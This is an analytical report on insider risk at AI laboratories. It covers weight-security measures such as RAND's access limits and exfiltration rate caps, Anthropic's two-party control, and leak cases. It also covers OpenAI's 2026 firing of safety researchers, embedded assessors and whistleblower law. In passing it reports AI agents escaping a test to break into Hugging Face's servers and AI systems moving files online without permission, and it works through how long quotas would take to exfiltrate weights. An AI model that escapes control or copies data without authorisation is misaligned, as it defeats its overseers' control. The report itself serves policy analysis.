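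In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers whose applications it approved. By early March the weights were circulating publicly. In January 2024 a model made by the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. RAND, citing press reports of these two leaks, counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, "and arguably two."

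It isn't clear how many people had access to either model, so we can't use these leaks to calculate a rate per person like Grimes's. Even a list of approved LLaMA applicants would undercount the people with access, because a researcher who downloads the weights to a shared computer may give access to everyone who uses that computer.

It is just as uncertain whether either leaker was a dissenting insider acting on principle. The person who first posted LLaMA seems never to have been publicly identified. Mensch described the Mistral leaker as over-enthusiastic, which sounds more like eagerness to share than a considered judgment about the public good, but as Mistral's chief executive he was not a neutral witness.

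The harm is also hard to establish. Meta openly released LLaMA's successor in July 2023, four months after the leak, so it evidently did not consider publishing such weights too dangerous. It may also have had commercial reasons, and its decision is weak evidence about the danger of releasing more capable models.

Both developers had given the weights to people they did not employ. OpenAI had avoided that risk with some GPT-2 testers by giving them only an interface.

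### Fewer people, fewer copies

RAND interviewed 32 experts and described five levels of security for weights. The second level, which is mostly good industry practice, isn't meant to stop insiders. The third is meant to stop disgruntled employees as well as criminal hackers. At that level, a laboratory keeps its weights in a few central places, and researchers can't make extra copies for themselves. Each full copy, for a new data centre for example, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

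The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless laboratories cut the number drastically, for example to the "low tens". Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggests that a laboratory can avoid much of this conflict by letting people use the weights without being able to read them directly.

It describes three ways to do this. The laboratory can provide only approved functions, such as one that accepts text and returns text. It can let researchers run any code they like on a server that releases data very slowly. Or it can let them work freely in a room that has no network connection and bar anyone from taking a storage device out. A laboratory that chooses the first option needs to check each function carefully, because even one that returns a single weight at a time would reveal the whole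 model to somebody who ran it often enough.

A slow server makes model weights hard to steal because the files are so large. In one of RAND's examples, a server can send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. In another, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, so one researcher using the full quota would need 83 years to steal the same model.

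Individual quotas give less protection than a model's full size suggests, because a compressed or partial copy may work nearly as well as the original. RAND advises laboratories to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its full size. One researcher could then take that part in a little over eight years, and 50 researchers who pooled their quotas could do it in two months. RAND therefore also proposes a fixed limit on the number of accounts, such as 50.

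The figures are not quite consistent. RAND suggests holding total output below, say, 1% of the model's size per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. A single researcher using a quota of one gigabyte a month would exceed that limit, with 12 gigabytes a year. Fifty researchers using their full quotas would stay within it only if the model were at least 60 terabytes. A laboratory with a smaller model would need much smaller quotas or far fewer accounts.

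These limits would also slow legitimate work. RAND notes that many existing methods, including popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally, need full access to the weights. Some of the researchers who lose access may be trying to find out whether a model is safe.

### From 1,000 people to 50

Suppose a laboratory reduces the number of people who can each copy the weights alone from 1,000 to 50. Assume that each of them has the same chance of releasing the weights in a given year, that they act independently, and that the weights can't get out any other way. The first two rows use the lowest and highest rates that Grimes found, and the other rows use invented rates.

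| Chance that one person releases the weights in a year | 1,000 people, one year | 50 people, one year | 50 people, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | 0.4% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 2.5 in ten thousand | 22% | 1.2% | 6% |
| 1 in a thousand | 63% | 4.9% | 22% |
| 1 in a hundred | nearly 100% | 39.5% | 92% |

Cutting access to 50 people lowers the yearly risk of a leak about twentyfold if each person is very unlikely to release the weights. If each has a 1% chance of doing so each year, a leak within five years is still very likely. Nobody knows which rate applies to a real laboratory.

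In the model of the curse, by contrast, the chance that an insider releases the weights depends on how harmful the release would be. The next table again uses errors with a standard deviation of 1, and each insider judges once.

| True value of release (V*) | 1,000 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| −2 | nearly 100% | 68% |
| −3 | 74% | 6.5% |
| −4 | 3% | 0.2% |

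At V* = −1, 50 people are still far too many. The cut protects best against releases that nearly all insiders recognise as harmful, as at −3, and does almost nothing when opinion is seriously divided.

Cutting the number of people who can copy the weights is more useful if those people fear the consequences of a release. If they expect to lose two units of V* by releasing the weights, a release at V* = −1 becomes as likely as the table's release at −3. The cut then lowers the chance of release from 74% to 6.5%, whereas without the expected loss a release would remain almost certain. Harsh enough penalties would also deter a release that ought to happen. At V* = +1, an expected loss of four units gives the same percentages.

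The assumption that everyone is equally likely to leak probably overstates the policy's benefit. A laboratory would first remove people who seldom use the weights, and they may be the least likely to copy them. Suppose each of the 50 people who keep access has a yearly chance of leaking of one in a thousand, and each of the 950 who lose it had a chance of one in ten thousand. The twentyfold cut in access then reduces the total yearly risk less than threefold, from 13.5% to 4.9%.

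Shorter access lists also leave other routes to the weights open. If outsiders have a separate 5% chance each year of stealing the weights, a laboratory with 50 insiders who each pose a one-in-a-thousand annual risk still faces a total annual risk of nearly 10%, about half of it from outside. A forgotten second copy on a less secure server could easily be such a route.

### Anthropic's two-party control

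Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began applying its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in May 2025. In a report that month, Anthropic said that an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and obtain a second party's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. As with the NSA's two-person rule, the benefit depends on how carefully the second person checks the request and whether insiders can choose someone sympathetic.

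Expiring permissions address a problem the NSA had after Snowden, when it could not say how many people held privileged access. If access lapses by default, fewer people hold it at any time, and those who want it back have to justify it. But many more people may be able to request access to the weights than have it on a given day, and a patient insider can wait for a good reason to ask.

Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, much as RAND had recommended. It called these limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them low enough that nobody could remove a model before being detected. It was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls and ways to bypass them. Partner companies had to provide equivalent protection, including approval controls for deploying models, which is sensible given how the Mistral model leaked.

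Anthropic undertook to protect the weights against "basic" insider risk, which it defined as risk from people who have no access, even temporary, to the systems that process the weights. The standard explicitly excludes "sophisticated" insider risk, defined as risk from anyone who has lasting access or can request temporary access. Despite its name, this category depends on access rather than technical skill, so it includes an ordinary engineer who is entitled to request access.

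Anthropic's policy excludes the insiders the unilateralist's curse is about from the threats it covers. Two-party control still applies to them, but Anthropic does not claim that its controls would be enough to stop them. According to Anthropic (2026), the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025 and described the revision as minor. It may have been minor for a laboratory worried mainly about criminals, but it leaves a large gap for one worried that an insider might release the weights on principle.

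Anthropic justified excluding the most capable state attackers by arguing that the model should not add much to the harm they can already do. That reasoning does not apply to an employee who publishes the weights, because the harm then depends on everyone who downloads them, including the criminals and terrorist groups that the safeguards are supposed to keep out.

These definitions describe the 2025 standard. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect that July. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic says it has been improving the ASL-3 safeguards since it introduced them, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. Such frameworks usefully match security measures to a model's capabilities, but a laboratory can meet a general standard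 whether 50 or 1,000 people can access the weights.

### Who could see what at OpenAI

OpenAI stated in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and that other companies could use its most capable models only through an interface. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes the statement. This policy limits how many organisations hold the weights, but a great many people at two large companies could still have access.

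A Reuters report carried by NDTV in autumn 2026 described much looser control over other secrets. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company kept most of its code in one repository. Anyone who could read it could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository was large and confusing, which may once have discouraged people from searching it, but AI agents can now search it for them.

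OpenAI replied that the repository did not contain its model weights, and that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. Both accounts could be true, because a company can guard its weights closely while sharing its code widely. The employees complained about who could read the code, which does not show that many people could have copied a model. RAND still recommends restricting any code that can access the weights or affects the security of the system, because somebody who can change that code may be able to get round the controls.

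Outsiders have also broken into AI laboratories. The security company Hacktron said that in July three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there reached internal systems, including the main repository. If a laboratory lets a thousand employees read its code, an outsider who takes over any one of their accounts may be able to read it too. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps against similar attacks. In October, another security company said it had breached Anthropic and reached internal discussions of sensitive model details.

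AI systems may pose a risk too. The New York Times, in an article carried by DT Next, reported that OpenAI's AI systems had moved files onto the open internet without permission. A list of authorised staff does not cover software that can copy files, and two-party control would need to apply to the software's requests too.

OpenAI had started to change its security practices before Reuters published its report. According to NDTV, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August, and OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Employees told both news organisations that they had warned executives about weak security and that the company had put speed first. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and invests heavily in security.

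### The hidden recorder

On 30 September 2026 a team searching an OpenAI conference room for surveillance equipment found a recording device plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI traced it to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer. He had joined its product team in July 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He was charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

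The allegations have since grown, but the evidence for the most serious ones is disputed. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports prosecutors' claims that his computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI and that he had uploaded some to Dropbox. In October, Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* reported prosecutors' further claim that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project.

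Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. On 24 November a magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, quotes a motion in which the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was over. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

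If the allegations are true, this was spying, and the unilateralist's curse explains it as poorly as it explains Jack Teixeira's leaks. Hall had principled reasons for secretly helping a foreign government, but nobody has suggested that Alfozan had any. Unlike a norm of deference, searches can catch a spy, and RAND recommends searching a laboratory's premises for unauthorised devices about once a month.

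The case also involves conversations, which no control on weights can protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report on the research ideas behind the models, mainly recommends compartmentalisation. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen can give away an important idea. RAND points out that laboratories can gather their weights on a few secure servers but cannot do the same with what people know. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, a theft that RAND's limits on copying weights would not have prevented.

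Compartmentalisation has the same drawback here as it had at Los Alamos. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preserve some of the openness of university research, partly to attract staff and partly because ideas from one project help another. The stricter levels of RAND's approach would heavily restrict ordinary research. A laboratory might accept those restrictions for its most valuable discoveries, but applying them to everything in a shared repository would probably not be worthwhile.

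### How much a clean record would prove

The clearest example of the curse at an AI laboratory would be an employee publishing a leading model's weights under their own name and defending the decision on principle. A lack of famous examples would be weak evidence that insiders can be trusted.

Few people have had access to model weights, and not for long. If five laboratories had each given 500 people access for three years, and nobody had released weights for reasons of principle, the record would cover 7,500 person-years without such a release. Even if the true rate were 4 in 10,000 per person per year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no releases in that time, so the record would not firmly rule out that rate. At a laboratory where 1,000 people had access, the same rate would mean a 33% chance of at least one release each year.

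Some releases may also go unrecognised. A person who posts weights anonymously, as happened with LLaMA, leaves no statement of motive. Laboratories have little reason to publicise attempts they stopped, and an employee who gives a copy to one outsider may never be discovered.

Dissenters at these companies also have better ways to object than leaking the weights. Many worry that powerful models are unsafe, and releasing the weights would make that problem worse. The OpenAI employees who spoke to reporters in 2026 described weak security without giving anyone a model. People who believe strongly in open weights can join a developer that publishes them, which leaves fewer such people at laboratories that keep their weights secret.

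None of these reasons is permanent. If developers stopped publishing strong models, people who believe in openness would have fewer places to work on open models, and more of them might work where the weights are secret. An insider who thought a model was giving one company dangerous power might also see publishing the weights as the safer choice, much as Hall feared an American monopoly on the bomb. A low rate of principled releases in the past would then be a poor guide to what insiders would do.

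## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. They deny leaking anything and believe OpenAI removed them because they pressed safety concerns. Nobody has published evidence that any of them released a secret, so the case is not a known example of the unilateralist's curse. It is a better test of deference norms, because all three were dismissed even though they say they followed the rules as they understood them.

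### From the Hugging Face investigation to the dismissals

In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers spent only six days on site. METR's report came out in late August.

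Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes friction over METR's access. Korbak thought METR was getting too little, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders.

The researchers also wanted companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" to catch misbehaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired for the investigation, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that would hide this reasoning. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, removed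 company secrets, and shared it with Greenblatt after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

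About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

### What each side says

The researchers say OpenAI gave them its reasons aloud and never in writing.

| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
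| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, through channels OpenAI had not approved | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She still had access from recruiting work, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

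On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to three bodies that oversee safety at the company. They denied being The Information's source and said the story had damaged their own work. They said OpenAI was still developing its policies on outside investigators during the Hugging Face investigation. They had also heard rumours about a leaked board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to write clear rules for working with outside organisations.

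OpenAI replied the next day in a statement, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI said the researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had found a serious breach of trust that their letter did not mention. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, and said it agreed that preserving monitorability needs a commitment from the whole industry.

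Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI spoke of a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. Later that month a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason. She also said the company did not object to Wang's email access itself, which makes it harder to tell what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

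OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, which policies they broke or what the further breach was. It is also unclear whether they all did the same thing. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source.

A company can have good reasons not to explain a dismissal in public, since doing so might reveal private matters or the secret itself. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI would refuse to give Korbak the details privately, as he says it did. It may have feared a lawsuit. The disappearing messages are a problem for the researchers too, because the best evidence of what Korbak and Balesni told Greenblatt may be gone. The public record does not show whether OpenAI dismissed people who had seriously misused its secrets or critics who had broken a minor rule.

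### Deferring to a disputed rule

Bostrom and colleagues' norm of obeying existing laws and customs works only if an insider can tell in advance what the rules allow. Balesni says he checked with his managers and coordinated with board members. If so, asking first did not protect him. If OpenAI's policies were as clear as the company says, the researchers put their own judgment above the rules, and OpenAI was right to enforce the norm.

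OpenAI writes these rules, decides who has broken them and holds most of the evidence. It has a legitimate interest in secrecy, because a competitor could copy a new model design. It also has an interest in keeping embarrassing facts from outsiders, and the same rule can serve both purposes.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that OpenAI was strict with its own safety staff but not with itself. Koch and the two co-authors support whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. Their objection to self-policing would still be sound even if these three dismissals were justified, because a company that alone decides what is sensitive can label bad news as sensitive.

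Suppose, in the basic model, that a manager decides whether an employee may tell an outside assessor about a problem, and that telling the assessor would do good (V* = +1). A manager whose errors have no bias and a standard deviation of 1 wrongly refuses 15.9% of the time. A manager who underrates disclosure by 1, because it would embarrass the company, refuses 50% of the time. With a bias of 2, the manager refuses 84% of the time, so employees who always deferred would withhold most of what the assessor needed to hear.

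Unclear rules also deter open conversations more than secret leaks. An employee who talks to an assessor through official channels leaves a record, whereas somebody who tips off a reporter tries not to. Suppose an employee thinks a conversation with an assessor would do one unit of good and being dismissed would do 50 units of harm. The employee should speak only if the chance of dismissal is below 2%. If the October dismissals persuade employees that the chance is 5%, they will stop having these conversations, even though 95% of them would not have led to dismissal. An anonymous leaker's chance of being caught may not have changed.

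There is some evidence of this fear, though it comes from the people OpenAI dismissed. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees will be too frightened to tell auditors what is going on. OpenAI says it never dismisses anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith.

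OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Whoever was right in each case, OpenAI and its safety staff still disagreed two and a half years later about what employees could share, and clearer written rules would help both sides.

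### Telling an assessor instead of the public

An approved outside assessor could give a dissenting insider someone to tell besides the employer and the public. The employee would describe the problem in confidence. The assessor, already cleared to see secret material, could check the company's records and ask other employees whether they had noticed the same thing. If the concern proved sound, the assessor could take it to someone with authority over the company, and later publish the conclusion without the secret details. If the employee was wrong, the assessor could find the mistake before anyone made anything public.

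An assessor who hears from several employees also learns how many of them share a concern, which the employees themselves may not know. Insiders would then get some of the benefits of a vote without one of them having to organise it. Daniel Ellsberg and Theodore Hall had no such assessor to approach.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, the company published its principles for assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 9 October it said it was finalising contracts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November.

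| Assessor | What it will examine | Extent of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A further assessment, of monitoring, has only preliminary agreement |
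| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December |

Most of these organisations will test models rather than receive complaints. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

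The rule about unapproved employees may help OpenAI prevent leaks, but it largely defeats the channel's purpose for a dissenting insider. The employer will learn who wants to talk and perhaps why, so somebody who fears retaliation is unlikely to use the channel.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which also limit publication. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These safeguards are useful, but announcing that OpenAI has refused to confirm a claim could help the company work out who made it.

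Fear among employees would make it much harder for Apollo to establish a finding independently. Suppose ten employees have noticed the same problem, each decides separately whether to speak, and Apollo needs accounts from at least two.

| Chance that each employee speaks | At least one speaks | At least two speak |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 85% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 9% |

If the chance that each employee speaks fell from 30% to 5%, Apollo would still hear about the problem 40% of the time. But it would seldom hear from a second person, so it would need to find other evidence in the records OpenAI lets it see.

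Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a way to report confidential findings without publishing them. OpenAI can request redactions from the public report, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access directly to it. This is less independent than telling a regulator, because the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, but it lets a concern bypass the managers involved. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

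Assessors also increase the number of people who could release a secret alone. Six more people make little difference at a company where many employees can already read each other's code, but OpenAI's suspicion of Greenblatt shows that it takes the risk seriously. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff employee-like access, but told its own employees not to share its model designs with METR. That seems a reasonable compromise for most subjects, but Balesni and Korbak had raised a concern about model designs that hide reasoning, and an assessor might be unable to judge those designs under such an exception.

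### Letters signed by many employees

An open letter lets employees say what they think without revealing secrets. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to allow criticism and to create an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

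"Right to Warn" accepts that employees should use such a process first once it exists. On this view, insiders owe restraint only if they have somebody suitable to defer to. OpenAI's assessors do not yet meet that condition, because an employee outside the approved list cannot approach Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge.

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 2026, had far more support. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Wang wrote that its 1,386 signatories, including her, were asking the US government to pace AI development. In their own letter, Wang, Korbak and Balesni wrote that 394 of those signatories worked at OpenAI. Wang guessed that the signatories made up about 8 to 10% of employees at the leading laboratories, which would mean those laboratories employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people.

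Signing shows concern about the pace of AI development, but it doesn't show a willingness to disclose secrets. Somebody who wants slower progress may be less inclined to leak a new technique, because competitors could use it to move faster. The 8% figure is therefore not a sound estimate of the chance that an insider will leak. Using it would give a 57% chance of a leak from a group of ten, which no evidence supports.

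The letter is more useful to an insider trying to imagine how colleagues would vote, because it shows that many people share a concern each might have thought unusual. However, it lists only supporters. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never seen it, and nobody asked them about releasing a particular secret. In November 2023 about 95% of OpenAI's employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Transformer notes that several prominent safety researchers appear not to have signed, so even a near-unanimous letter can lack the signatures of the people who know most about a particular risk.

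### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above the employee or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act.

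The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain model behavior, such as helping someone with a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act also exempts employees' reports from the state's public-records law, so telling the attorney general a secret does not make it public.

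The act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. An employee who reasonably believes OpenAI is breaking its framework can therefore report that as a violation of the act. The attorney general may well be willing to act on such a report. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that California sued OpenAI in November and that the attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

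SB 53 does not protect an employee who reports a danger to METR, a journalist or the public, so it would not cover Korbak's conversations with METR, even though OpenAI had assigned him to have them. Concerns that he and the others raised inside the company might be protected if they had reason to believe the danger met the act's definition. If they could show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to give a court the reasons it has not made public and prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

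The act also leaves out contractors and employees whose jobs have nothing to do with safety incidents. An engineer outside those jobs who discovered a dangerous practice would have to rely on other laws. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a supervisor. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Neither law helps much if the practice is dangerous but legal.

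Company policy fills some of these gaps. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* forbids retaliation and describes an anonymous hotline open to all employees. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment by a leading AI company. But OpenAI's own teams, including its security team, handle reports of possible violations, which gives employees who distrust the company reason to distrust the hotline too.

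These protections make a confidential report much less risky than publication for an insider deciding alone. That is a sensible response to the curse, because officials can check a mistaken report before it does any harm. But the protections do little for an insider whose report officials ignore, or who believes the public must know about conduct that is legal. That person must still choose between silence and an unprotected disclosure.

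A federal law could also weaken these protections. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluations. If Congress passed such a bill, California employees could no longer be able to report a company's breach of its safety framework as a violation of state law, even if SB 53's rules against retaliation survived.
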